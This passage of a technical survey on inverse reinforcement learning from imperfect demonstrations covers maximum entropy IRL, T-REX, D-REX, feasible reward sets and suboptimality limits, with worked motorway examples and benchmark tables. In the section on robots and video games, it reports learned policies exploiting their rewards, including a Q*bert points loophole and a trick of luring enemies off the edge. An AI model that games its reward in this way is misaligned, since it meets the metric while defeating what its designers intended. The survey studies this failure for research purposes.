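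Ziebart and colleagues designed the method to predict the routes of taxi drivers. They collected GPS records of 25 drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles, and described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route. The differences are modest but statistically significant. The results show that the model predicts drivers' routes well, but they don't show that its routes are better than the drivers' own.

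### Going past the demonstrations

Ziebart and colleagues also suggest recommending routes. A recommender would presumably pick the route with the highest learned reward instead of drawing one at random, so the route's features need not match the demonstrators' average. This route scores at least as well as the average demonstration under the learned weights. Whether it is also better under the true weights depends on how close the learned weights are to them.

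Suppose the four motorway drivers are the only possible paths:

| Recordings from | Average features | Learned weights | Value of the random policy | Best driver under the learned weights | That driver's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.41, 0.41) | 0.5 | C | 0.7 |
| A, B and D | (0.4, 0.4) | (−1.12, −1.12) | 0.4 | D | 0.2 |

In both rows the random policy matches the demonstrations exactly. Optimizing the learned reward produces a driver much better than the demonstrators in the first row and the worst driver in the second.

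The sign changes because the method implicitly compares the demonstrations with the average of all possible paths. Under the learned weights, the demonstrations never score below that average, because zero weights, which make every path equally likely, would then fit the recordings better. Here the average of all four drivers is (0.475, 0.475). The average of A and B is slightly above it, and adding D pulls the demonstrations' average below it. If A and B supply equal numbers of the other recordings, the weights turn negative when more than one recording in twelve comes from D.

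Four competent drivers are an unusually good set of alternatives. In real driving, most possible paths run off the road, so even D would be better than average. But bad recordings still distort the weights, because the method cannot identify them as failures and counts every recording equally in the demonstrators' average. A recording that is far from the rest moves that average more than an ordinary one does.

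Optimizing the learned reward works best when the demonstrators' errors resemble the model's randomness. If the drivers choose paths with probability proportional to the exponential of the true reward, enough recordings reveal the weights (as far as they affect which paths are better), and the optimizer removes the noise from the drivers' choices. It cannot remove an error that all the drivers share, such as leaving too little room, because such an error is indistinguishable from a preference in the recordings.

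### T-REX: ranked demonstrations

If somebody tells the learner that D is the worst driver, D's recordings become useful evidence of what to avoid. This is the idea behind T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, describe as follows:

1. Someone ranks the recordings from worst to best.
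2. The program repeatedly picks two recordings of different rank and cuts a short stretch from each.
3. A neural network assigns a reward to every state, and the program adds up the rewards over each stretch. Training adjusts the network so that the stretch from the better recording gets the higher total.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximize the learned reward.

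If r̂(worse) and r̂(better) are the two totals, the training loss for the pair is

−log [ exp r̂(better) / (exp r̂(worse) + exp r̂(better)) ]

The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the correct order. If the totals are 3 for the better stretch and 2 for the worse one, this probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the totals are swapped, the loss is 1.31.

Short stretches provide many training examples from a few recordings, but some are labeled wrong because a good run can contain a bad stretch. Learning the reward doesn't require a record of the demonstrators' actions. It also requires no planning, unlike Abbeel and Ng's search.

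### What a ranking reveals about the weights

With a linear reward, each comparison limits the possible weights. On the motorway, ranking A above D means that w·(μ(A) − μ(D)) > 0, so 0.7 times the speed weight is more than 0.1 times the clearance weight. Ranking B above D gives the same condition with the two weights exchanged. Together, these conditions mean that both weights must be positive and neither can be more than seven times the other.

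The two comparisons therefore give the learner the signs that Syed and Schapire's designer had to supply, and also narrow down the weights. If the weights sum to one, C is now certain to beat the average demonstration by 0.3. If A and B also rank equal, the two weights must be equal, which makes C the best of the four drivers. In a funeral procession, someone would have ranked D first, and the same calculation would have given two negative weights. The feature averages are identical in the two cases, so the difference in what the learner infers comes entirely from the ranking.

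Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, measure this kind of gain. They define the ambiguity of a reward as the volume of all weight vectors, of limited length, that are consistent with what the learner knows. Each comparison restricts the weights to one side of a plane through the origin. They prove that a ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowing which policy is optimal, because the full ranking contains every comparison between the optimal policy and the others and may add others.

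The additional comparisons matter if circumstances change. In the paper's example, an agent chooses among three actions, and the demonstrator always takes the best one. The agent can't learn from this which of the other two is worse, although the difference may be huge. If the best action later stops working, the agent has no basis for choosing between the others.

They also prove that ambiguity falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, if these are random. Each random half-space rules out about half of the wrong weight vectors that remain, so removing x% of them takes

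k = log₂( 1 / (1 − x/100) )

comparisons. Seven are enough to remove 99%, and ten to remove 99.9%. The motorway happens to come close to this rate. Ranking A above D leaves half of all directions for w, adding B above D leaves about 20%, and ranking A above B as well leaves 10%, where the formula predicts 50%, 25% and 12.5%.

In practice the comparisons aren't random, and Brown and colleagues say sampling random ones is infeasible. Twelve ranked recordings give 66 pairs, but many are redundant. For example, if A ranks above B and B ranks above D, a linear reward that fits both pairs must also rank A above D.

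### D-REX: a ranking made with noise

People may find it tedious to rank recordings, and often nobody has done it. In the same paper, Brown, Goo and Niekum introduce D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), which produces a ranking without a judge:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrators' actions by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the copy with increasing amounts of noise. At noise level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and the copied action otherwise.
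3. Rank each run by its noise level, so that less noise counts as better.
4. Learn a reward from these rankings with T-REX, and train a new policy on it.

The random actions gradually degrade whatever the demonstrators were doing well. If collisions become more common as noise increases, collisions are probably bad, and if clearance shrinks, clearance is probably good. A feature that is equally common at all noise levels probably doesn't matter. D-REX makes explicit the comparison with random behaviour that is implicit in the maximum entropy method, and repeats it at several noise levels.

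D-REX doesn't need anyone to rank the demonstrations. It assumes instead that the demonstrators are much better than random and that adding noise to a copy of their behaviour makes it steadily worse. Brown and colleagues support this with a simplified calculation. Suppose there are many actions to choose from, and the copy chooses the best one with probability β. If noise replaces its choice with a random action with probability ε, the share of wrong actions is 1 − β(1 − ε). With β = 0.6, the share is 40% without noise, 70% at ε = 0.5 and 100% when every action is random. The calculation doesn't measure how much each wrong action lowers the score. Brown and colleagues also tested copies on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, and found that their true scores fell almost steadily as noise increased.

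Even in these games, zero noise was not always best, because a copy with no randomness often got stuck. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, it could fail to launch a new ball after losing one. Brown and colleagues therefore used 2% noise as their best level.

The assumption fails for a demonstrator like Syed and Schapire's bad driver, who was trying to hit cars. Noise would presumably reduce collisions, so D-REX would learn a reward that favors them.

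Ranking runs by noise level may also provide less information about the reward than the number of runs suggests. If adding noise moves the copy's feature expectations in a straight line towards those of a random policy, the difference between any two noise levels points in the same direction. Every comparison then gives the same half-space of reward weights, so one pair of noise levels would be enough. The method learns more if different noise levels degrade different features, or if individual runs vary in informative ways, but variation between runs also puts some pairs in the wrong order.

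### When improvement is guaranteed

Brown, Goo and Niekum also give a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator. Let the learned reward be w·φ(s), with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, and let e(s) be the difference between the true reward and the learned one. This error includes mistakes in the learned weights as well as missing features, so it is at least as large as the representation error for weights of this size. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the learner's policy. Then:

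V(π*) − V(π̂) = w·(μ(π*) − μ(π̂)) + E over π* of Σₜ γᵗ e(sₜ) − E over π̂ of Σₜ γᵗ e(sₜ)

Since the absolute weights sum to at most 1, the first term is at most ε_Φ, the largest difference between the two policies on any single feature. The error terms add at most 2‖e‖∞/(1 − γ), as they did with an incomplete feature list. So

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ ε_Φ + 2‖e‖∞/(1 − γ)

The right-hand side limits how far the learner falls short of the optimum. If the demonstrator's shortfall, V(π*) − V(demonstrator), is larger, the learner must be better than the demonstrator. (The last line of the published proof has a minus sign before the error term, but the plus sign in the theorem is correct.)

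Suppose the demonstrator's shortfall is 3, γ is 0.9 and the learned reward is wrong by at most 0.1 in any state. The error term is 2 × 0.1/0.1 = 2, so ε_Φ must be less than 1. If features lie between 0 and 1, their discounted totals range from 0 to 10, and the learner's total for every feature must be within a tenth of that range of the optimal policy's. If the reward can be wrong by up to 0.15, the error term is 3 and the guarantee no longer holds.

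If the learner finds the exact best policy for its learned reward, ε_Φ can be dropped from the bound. Any policy's values under the true and learned rewards differ by at most ‖e‖∞/(1 − γ), and π̂ is at least as good as π* under the learned reward. The learner's shortfall is therefore at most 2‖e‖∞/(1 − γ), whatever its features are. In the example, the learner would beat the demonstrator by at least 1.

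The condition is sufficient but not necessary. On the motorway, with equal weights and no error in the reward, C is optimal and the average demonstration scores 0.3 less. A learner that drives like A differs from C by 0.6 in clearance, so it fails the condition, but it still scores 0.5, which is higher than the demonstrations' average of 0.4.

The theorem is not specific to rankings. In effect, the learner outperforms the demonstrator if it is closer to the optimum. Nobody can check this condition from demonstrations alone, because both shortfalls, ε_Φ and the error all depend on the true reward. But the theorem explains why these methods are most promising with poor demonstrators, who leave the learner the most room for error.

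### Robots and video games in 2019

Brown, Goo and colleagues tested T-REX on three simulated robots whose task was to run forward as fast as possible. They took demonstrations from a reinforcement learning agent at various points early in its training and ranked them by their true scores. Higher stages include better demonstrations. The scores are distances travelled:

| Robot | Stage | Best demonstration | T-REX |
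|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 |
| Hopper | 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 |
| Hopper | 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 |
| Hopper | 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 |
| Ant | 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Ant | 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 |

In two of its three stages, Hopper came close to 15.9, the distance it reached when trained on the true reward. But in Ant's second stage, T-REX travelled less than a seventh as far as the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues attribute this shortfall to a weaker correlation between the learned reward and the true one. The learners also received the standard penalty for large forces, which gave them a little information about the true reward but did not by itself make the robots move forward.

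Ranking the demonstrations by when the agent produced them, which assumes the agent was improving, worked about as well in most stages. In Ant's second stage it did even worse, with a distance of 1.3.

D-REX scored 973 on HalfCheetah after learning from a single 1,000-step demonstration that scored 188. On Hopper, it averaged 2,072, with a standard deviation of 1,574, while the best demonstration scored 1,168. GAIL scored about 2,700 on Hopper even though its objective is only to match the demonstrator, so a high score there is not in itself evidence of a well-learned reward.

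Both methods also played Atari games from the screen image, with the score hidden. They learned from different demonstrations, so each method's scores should be compared with those of its own demonstrations, in the column to the left. The last column gives the scores of an agent that had no demonstrations and received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed in the game.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
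|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

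T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in six of seven. Both results use the best of three training runs, which overstates the typical performance of methods whose results vary between runs.

The last column weakens part of the case for D-REX. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, rewarding survival alone was enough to beat the best demonstration, much as rewarding novelty alone was for Zhao and colleagues. Enduro and Seaquest are better tests, because a player can prolong those games indefinitely by doing nothing. D-REX beat its demonstrator in both, though only by 11% in Seaquest. To discourage idling, Brown and colleagues added recordings of a player who does nothing and ranked them last. They admit that this encodes some knowledge of the games.

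A high score also doesn't show that the learner inferred what the demonstrator wanted. In Q*bert, T-REX's learned reward predicted the true score poorly, and the policy succeeded by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, which didn't happen in any demonstration. In the same game, D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

T-REX performed fairly well with imperfect rankings. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared videos of the games, and their majority judgements agreed with the true scores 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It did less well when the demonstrators were human players, even though the rankings were correct. It beat the best human score in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but scored 551 in Ms Pacman, where the best human score was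 1,360, and zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where it was 2,600.

### Failures of extrapolation in newer work

Researchers still use T-REX's loss. *TROFI* (2025) uses it to learn a reward from a ranked subset of recordings when training policies on existing data. But newer experiments have made T-REX's failures clearer. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) retested T-REX to compare it with their own method, and reported averages over three training runs instead of the best run. They also tried a version of T-REX whose learned reward is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, such as the lander's position and speed.

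| Task | Average demonstration | T-REX | T-REX with chosen features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 116 | 199 | 199 |
| Hopper | 858 | 1,335 | 2,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,017 | 1,535 |
| Walker2d | 891 | 20 | 90 |
| Lunar lander | 113 | −171 | 195 |
| Lunar lander, human players | 173 | −569 | −310 |

T-REX beat the average demonstration on three tasks and fell far below it on the other three. The chosen features helped on every task except Cartpole, where both versions did equally well, and they turned one failure into a success. Shah and colleagues did little tuning for individual tasks, so a more careful setup might have avoided some of the failures. Still, the results suggest that a ranking does not reliably produce improvement.

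A learner that aggressively optimizes an estimated reward often concentrates on one or a few features and lets the others get worse. In Cartpole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, T-REX kept the pole upright almost perfectly but moved the cart much more than the demonstrators had. The task's score does not penalize this extra movement, though a demonstrator might have objected to it.

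*SPLASH!* (2025) attributes T-REX's poor results on Hero and Montezuma's Revenge partly to comparing segments from different parts of a long task. For example, comparing a segment of climbing a ladder from a better run with a segment of fighting an enemy from a worse run reveals little about what made the first run better.

A learner can also infer the wrong reward from correct rankings. In the motorway example with a third feature, A and B drove smoothly and D did not. Suppose smoothness doesn't matter to the passengers but the network can detect it. A reward for smoothness alone ranks A and B above D, as the true reward does. A learner that optimizes it would choose A or B and never C, which gives the roughest ride. Repeatedly ranking the same three drivers would not correct the mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) approaches such ambiguity by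 considering the whole set of rewards that remain possible, given stated bounds on how suboptimal the demonstrators are.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot arm that should pick up the larger box. If the large box is red and the small one blue in every comparison, a network can fit all the preferences using colour alone. It may then choose a small red box over a large blue one. To prevent this, they ask people to give a short reason with each preference, such as "because it picks up the large box". The reason identifies which feature matters, which a ranking alone cannot do if several features vary together. Training splits the network's description of a run into a part aligned with the reason and a remainder, and pushes the network to explain the preference using the aligned part.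 They report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods when such correlations change.

A learned reward also becomes less reliable as the learner improves, because a better policy reaches states that no ranked recording contains. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore keep retraining their reward on the learner's own runs. They start from unranked recordings by several demonstrators and assume that each demonstrator mixes the same optimal behaviour with the same suboptimal behaviour, in unknown proportions. They first train a network to tell the demonstrators apart and use it to estimate these proportions and the probability that each action is optimal.

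Under that assumption, the demonstrators' average features lie on a straight line between those of the suboptimal policy and those of the optimal one. In one test by Pan and colleagues, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's behaviour was optimal, so the demonstrators occupied a short stretch near the suboptimal end. They report that their learner performed about as well as methods trained only on the optimal part of the data, which puts it far outside the demonstrators' hull. The recordings alone don't show which end of the line is optimal, so the method requires asking an expert about at least one example.

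## Several imperfect demonstrators: which rewards remain possible

Pan and colleagues needed an expert to tell them which end of their line was the good one. It also helps to know how far each demonstrator could be from the best possible policy. A driving instructor, for example, may be confident that a pupil drives almost as well as possible without being able to write down what makes driving good. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues turn such judgements into constraints on the reward. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on its suboptimality (the best possible value minus the demonstrator's own). The learner discards every reward under which some demonstrator would exceed its limit.

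The rewards that remain possible form the feasible reward set. Earlier work defined this set for a single optimal demonstrator as all the rewards under which that demonstrator is optimal. Maximum entropy and max-margin methods immediately pick one reward by a fixed rule, whereas working with the feasible set postpones that choice.

### Two limits on the motorway

Under the true weights (0.5, 0.5), drivers A and B each fall 0.2 short of C, the best driver. Suppose the learner has recordings of A and B, a guarantee that neither falls short by more than 0.2, and the constraint that the weights' absolute values sum to one. It is not given the weights or their signs.

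| Candidate weights | Best driver | A's shortfall | B's shortfall | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | C | 0.20 | 0.20 | Yes |
| (0.6, 0.4) | C | 0.12 | 0.28 | No |
| (0.2, 0.8) | B | 0.48 | 0 | No |
| (1, 0) | A | 0 | 0.80 | No |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | D | 0.30 | 0.30 | No |

Only the weight vector (0.5, 0.5) satisfies both limits. If both weights are positive, A's limit requires speed to have at least half the weight, because otherwise C would beat A by more than 0.2. B's limit likewise requires clearance to have at least half, so the weights must be equal. If the signs differ, A and B are 0.8 apart, and if both weights are negative, at least one of the two falls short of D by 0.3 or more, so in both cases A or B breaks its limit.

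A learner that optimizes the remaining reward drives like C and scores 0.7, well above both demonstrators, even though nobody ranked the recordings or told it the signs of the features. Its only extra information is the two limits, which in this example exactly equal the true shortfalls.

A limit on the shortfall also requires fixing the size of the reward, because halving all the weights halves every shortfall. If the weights' absolute values did not have to sum to one, the funeral procession reward could become possible again with weights (−0.3, −0.3), under which A and B fall short by only 0.18.

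### Linear constraints and a shrinking set

Kim and colleagues give every state-action pair its own reward. The rewards are non-negative and sum to one over all pairs, which fixes their size. Let r be the vector of rewards and d an occupancy measure, scaled so that its entries sum to one. The value of a policy is then r·d, and the limit εₖ on demonstrator k requires

r·(d − dₖ) ≤ εₖ for every achievable d

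Each of these inequalities is linear in r. Checking the corners of the achievable set would be enough, but there are far too many of them. Linear programming offers a way round this, with one auxiliary number v(s) for each state:

- v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ E[v(next state)], for every state and action
- (1 − γ) E[v(starting state)] − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ, for every demonstrator

The first condition makes v(s) at least as large as the most any policy can earn from s onwards, and the smallest v that satisfies it is the optimal value. A grid of 400 cells with five actions needs 2,400 variables, 2,000 inequalities of the first kind, and one inequality of the second kind for each demonstrator.

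A new demonstrator adds an inequality, so the feasible set either shrinks or stays the same. It shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's limit is smaller than its largest shortfall under any reward that was still feasible. Theorem 3.5 gives a sufficient condition that is easier to check. If the earlier demonstrators used n state-action pairs between them and the new one spends a share α of its time on other pairs, the set shrinks whenever the new demonstrator's limit is below α/n.

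The proof uses a reward of 1/n on each of the n pairs and zero elsewhere. The earlier demonstrators all earn the maximum under this reward, so their limits don't rule it out, but the newcomer earns α/n less. With 100 pairs and a newcomer who spends half its time elsewhere, the newcomer's limit would have to be below 0.005 to rule this reward out. The threshold is so low because the rewards must sum to one, which leaves little for each pair. A newcomer with a much higher limit may still rule out other rewards.

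### Close to the demonstrators' hull

To measure how far the set has narrowed, Kim and colleagues use the truly optimal policy, whose occupancy measure is d\*. The mismatch is the largest shortfall of d\* under any surviving reward. Their results assume that the limits are correct, so that no limit rules out the rewards they want to recover. Theorem 3.6 then states that

mismatch ≤ min over mixtures of [ ‖d_mix − d\*‖₁ + ε_mix ]

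where d_mix is the occupancy measure of a mixture of demonstrators, ε_mix is the average of their limits in the same proportions, and the double bars with a 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences.

For any reward that remains possible, a mixture's shortfall is the average of its components' shortfalls, so it is at most ε_mix. Because no reward is larger than 1, the values of d_mix and d\* differ by at most the distance between them. Adding these two bounds gives the theorem.

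A small bound requires at least one good demonstrator. If the bracket equals b for some mixture, the average limit is at most b, so at least one demonstrator has a limit of b or less. If the limits are correct, that demonstrator is within b of the optimum. A similar conclusion follows from the distance alone. A mixture within η of d\* loses at most η under the true reward, and its value is the average of its components' values, so at least one component also loses at most η.

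Theorem 3.6 alone therefore cannot guarantee that a learner will do much better than its best demonstrator, because whenever the bound is small, the best demonstrator has little room to improve. The learner could also copy the demonstrator with the lowest limit, whose guaranteed shortfall is never larger than the theorem's bound.

In the motorway example, the bound is far from tight. The equal mix of A and B differs from C by 0.2 on each feature and has an average limit of 0.2, so it gives a bound of 0.4. The actual mismatch is zero, because C is optimal under the only weights that remain possible.

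### Ruling out a reward from further away

Theorem 3.7 describes how distant demonstrators can achieve this. Take any wrong reward r̃ under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ. The theorem requires a reward r′ under which d\* is optimal, and a demonstrator k, such that:

- the optimal policy's lead over demonstrator k is larger under r̃ than under r′, or in symbols (r̃ − r′)·(d\* − dₖ) > 0;
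- under r′, demonstrator k's shortfall is between εₖ − δ and εₖ, so it has nearly used up its limit.

If every such r̃ has a suitable r′ and k, the mismatch is at most δ. These conditions don't require any demonstrator to be close to d\*.

For a worked case, let r̃ be the weights (0.2, 0.8), under which B is the best driver and C falls short by 0.04. Let r′ be the true weights, and use A as the demonstrator. Under r′, C leads A by 0.20, which is A's whole limit. Under r̃, C's lead grows to 0.44. A's shortfall under r̃ is then

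0.04 (C's shortfall) + 0.24 (growth in C's lead over A) + 0.20 (A's shortfall under r′) = 0.48

This exceeds A's limit of 0.20, so the learner can discard r̃. The learner knows that A, an ordinary driver who tailgates, is only slightly suboptimal, which rules out a reward that puts most of its weight on clearance.

The theorem's conditions are more demanding than they seem. If r̃ rewards only actions that the optimal policy never takes, the optimal policy earns nothing under r̃ and cannot outscore anyone, so the first condition fails for every choice of r′ and k. The theorem can then apply only if δ is at least the largest share of time that any policy can spend on such an action. The learner may still rule out these rewards directly, because demonstrators who never take the action also fall short under them. Similarly, the funeral procession's weights fail the theorem's first condition for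 A and B, yet both drivers exceed their limits under those weights.

### Rewards that always survive

A reward that is the same for every state and action satisfies any set of limits. All policies are optimal under it. Kim and colleagues recognize this as a serious ambiguity, because a program that searches for any reward within the limits may return one that does not distinguish good behaviour from bad.

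The same construction also puts a lower bound on the mismatch in some problems. These problems have an action that neither the optimal policy nor any demonstrator ever uses. If some policy can use that action often enough, the constant reward can include a small bonus for it, sized so that a policy devoted to the action gains exactly the smallest declared limit. Every demonstrator then falls short by that amount, which is within its own limit, so the reward remains possible. The optimal policy falls short by the same amount, so the mismatch cannot drop below the smallest limit, however many demonstrators there are. Kim and colleagues conclude that sufficient coverage permits exact recovery of the feasible set, but in problems with such an action, exact recovery requires that someone declare a demonstrator optimal.

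A learner that optimized this reward would repeat the useless action forever and could do worse than every demonstrator. The problem does not arise in the motorway example because there are only two features and their weights add up to a fixed total, which excludes nearly constant rewards.

Kim and colleagues offer three remedies. The main one is to choose, from the rewards that remain possible, the one under which the average demonstrator most outperforms a baseline policy known to be much worse. This resembles D-REX's comparison with noisy behaviour, and both assume that the demonstrators are better than a specific alternative.

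Another remedy is to use known gaps between demonstrators. Knowing that A beats D by at least 0.3 rules out a constant reward.

The last remedy requires every action that no demonstrator used to be worse than the best available one by a fixed margin. With a margin of 0.5 and a smallest limit of 0.1, a policy that spends 40% of its time on such actions must fall short by at least 0.1. This stops the learner from pursuing useless actions, but it also penalizes good actions that no demonstrator tried, so the learner can recombine what its demonstrators did more easily than it can invent something new.

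### Where maximum entropy and rankings can go wrong

Both comparison methods fit a single reward to all the recordings at once. One is a version of maximum entropy that gives each demonstrator its own level of randomness, set in advance from that demonstrator's declared limit. The other uses T-REX's ranking loss. According to Proposition 3.9, the error of either method can stay constant even when the bound in Theorem 3.6 is arbitrarily small.

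The example for maximum entropy has one state and two actions. A good demonstrator takes the better action 99% of the time and has a limit of 0.01. Several bad demonstrators always take the worse action and have a limit of 1, which rules out no rewards. Under the rewards that remain possible, the worse action can be worth at most about 0.01 more than the better one, however many bad demonstrators there are. Maximum entropy favors rewards that make all the demonstrators' choices probable. If it assumes the same moderate randomness for everyone (an inverse temperature of 1), three bad demonstrators are enough to make the learned reward of the worse action higher by at least 0.9, out of a possible 1.

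Treating the bad demonstrators as more random helps but doesn't remove the problem. With inverse temperatures of 10 for the good demonstrator and 0.1 for the bad ones, 204 bad demonstrators are enough to produce an error of at least 0.5.

In the ranking example, only the first of three actions has any value. One demonstrator always takes it, two nearly always take the second action, and a fourth always takes the third. The ranking places each of the first three demonstrators above the fourth but does not compare those three with each other. All these comparisons are correct, yet the ranking loss assigns the entire reward to the second action.

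This failure depends on the missing comparisons. If the ranking also places the optimal demonstrator above the two who prefer the second action, the same loss assigns the entire reward to the first action. In both examples, the data include an optimal or nearly optimal demonstrator whose limit identifies it as such, so a learner could do well by copying that demonstrator. The proposition shows that the older estimators can fail to use this information, but not that declared limits let a learner outperform its best demonstrator.

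### Portals on a grid

The main experiment of Kim and colleagues uses a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals, each of which carries the agent from its entrance to a fixed exit. The agent can move in four directions or press IN, which does nothing except at an entrance. The demonstrators know about some portals and otherwise take the best route that ignores them. In one series, the first demonstrator knows one portal, the second knows two, and so on up to an optimal demonstrator who knows all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knows a different single portal, so adding demonstrators covers more portals without improving the quality of the demonstrators.

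Each demonstrator supplied 100 recordings of 40 steps. The feasible-set method chose its reward by the lead over a baseline, with every limit set to 0.1. Maximum entropy used an inverse temperature of 1 for everyone. The table gives the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower is better:

| Series | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
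| Increasing knowledge | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most interesting, because no demonstrator in that series is good. Twenty drivers who each know one shortcut were enough to learn a reward under which using all 20 shortcuts is almost optimal, while maximum entropy hardly improved.

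Kim and colleagues say that Theorem 3.7 predicts this improvement, but the theorem's guarantee is very weak on this grid. A policy that moves to a cell near the middle and repeats the action IN there forever spends about 61% of its discounted time on a state-action pair that the optimal policy never uses. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee a mismatch below 0.61, and every result for the feasible-set method is below that with just one demonstrator. However many demonstrators there are, at least one reward still in the feasible set has a mismatch of at least 0.1, the common limit. The learned rewards had smaller mismatches than that, so the rule that selected them from the set must account for much of the result.

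A constant reward would score a perfect zero on this measure despite being useless for training, although the selection rule guards against constant rewards. The experiment is encouraging evidence that the method can combine partial knowledge into a better reward. Whether a learner would then outperform its demonstrators is untested, because nobody trained a policy on the learned rewards and compared its performance with theirs.

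### Arithmetic with five tools

A second experiment fine-tunes Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic questions. A correct answer is a chain of one to five calls to tools that add, subtract, multiply, divide or raise to a power. Each of five artificial demonstrators uses only one of the tools and writes "unknown" in place of the others. After training on 2,000 questions, the model is given 200 new ones. For each, it scores the correct answer and a copy of it with one wrong tool name.

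The feasible-set method gave the correct answer the higher score 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% of the time with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing. These are averages over ten runs, and Kim and colleagues again set all the limits to 0.1.

The two methods received different information. The feasible-set method had a baseline answer of "unknown" at every step. When all five demonstrators are present, one gives the correct tool at each step and the other four give "unknown". Subtracting the baseline leaves +0.2 for the correct tool and −0.2 for "unknown", so the comparison with the baseline already points the model towards the right tool. Maximum entropy had no baseline, and "unknown" appeared four times as often as the correct call in its demonstrations. The experiment did not include a version with the baseline but without the limits,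 which would have shown how much the limits contribute.

### Weaker experts alongside an optimal one

Poiani, Curti and colleagues had already combined declared limits with a feasible set in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but their learner also observes an optimal expert. Their motivating example is a racing company with recordings of professionals, test drivers and young talents.

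In their simplest case, an agent chooses once between two actions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The optimal expert takes the first action, which shows only that its reward is at least as high as the second's, so half of the possible pairs of rewards remain. A weaker expert takes the second action and is known to earn at most 0.5 less than the optimal expert, so the two rewards differ by at most 0.5. This removes a quarter of the remaining pairs, whereas a limit of 0.1 instead of 0.5 would remove 81%.

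When the weaker expert takes an action that the optimal expert avoids, it shows that the action is not very bad. The loss from each use of the action is at most the weaker expert's limit on total loss divided by the discounted number of times it takes the action. For example, if the limit is 1 and the discounted count is five, the expert can lose at most 0.2 each time. Where the weaker expert acts like the optimal one, its recordings add no information.

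A learner that has the optimal expert's policy cannot do better in the same environment. The extra constraints help when the environment changes and the learner must choose between actions that the optimal expert never needed. Poiani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, estimating the smaller set of rewards never takes less data than estimating the set for one expert, and that it can take much more if a weaker expert chooses some of its actions very rarely.

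Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that learning the feasible set of a single optimal expert can require a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states, even if rewards and transitions are linear in known features. If the feature list is short, the set may contain only the reward that is zero everywhere, because no weighted sum of the features separates the expert's actions from the alternatives. They propose measuring how compatible any given reward is with the demonstrations instead of recovering the whole set. In such linear problems, the amount of exploration this requires does not grow with the number of states.

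### Where the limits could come from

Poiani and colleagues give three situations in which a designer could calculate a limit without knowing the reward. The last column applies their formulas with γ = 0.9, where total reward ranges from 0 to 10:

| What the designer knows about the weaker expert | Limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It is optimal for the same reward in an environment whose transition probabilities differ by at most x in total | 2γx / (1 − γ)² | x = 0.01 gives 1.8 |
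| It is optimal for the same reward with a different discount factor γ′ | 2\|γ − γ′\| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)) | γ′ = 0.89 gives 1.8 |
| Its action probabilities differ from the optimal expert's by at most x in total, in every state | x / (1 − γ) | x = 0.1 gives 1 |

The limits soon become too loose to be useful. A discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9 already gives a limit of 10, which every policy satisfies. The formula in the last row also needs the optimal policy, which a learner without an optimal demonstrator doesn't have.

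Measured results are a more practical source. Lap times would show how far a young driver is behind the fastest possible lap, if speed is what matters and someone can estimate that lap. But anyone who can measure this already knows a lot about the reward.

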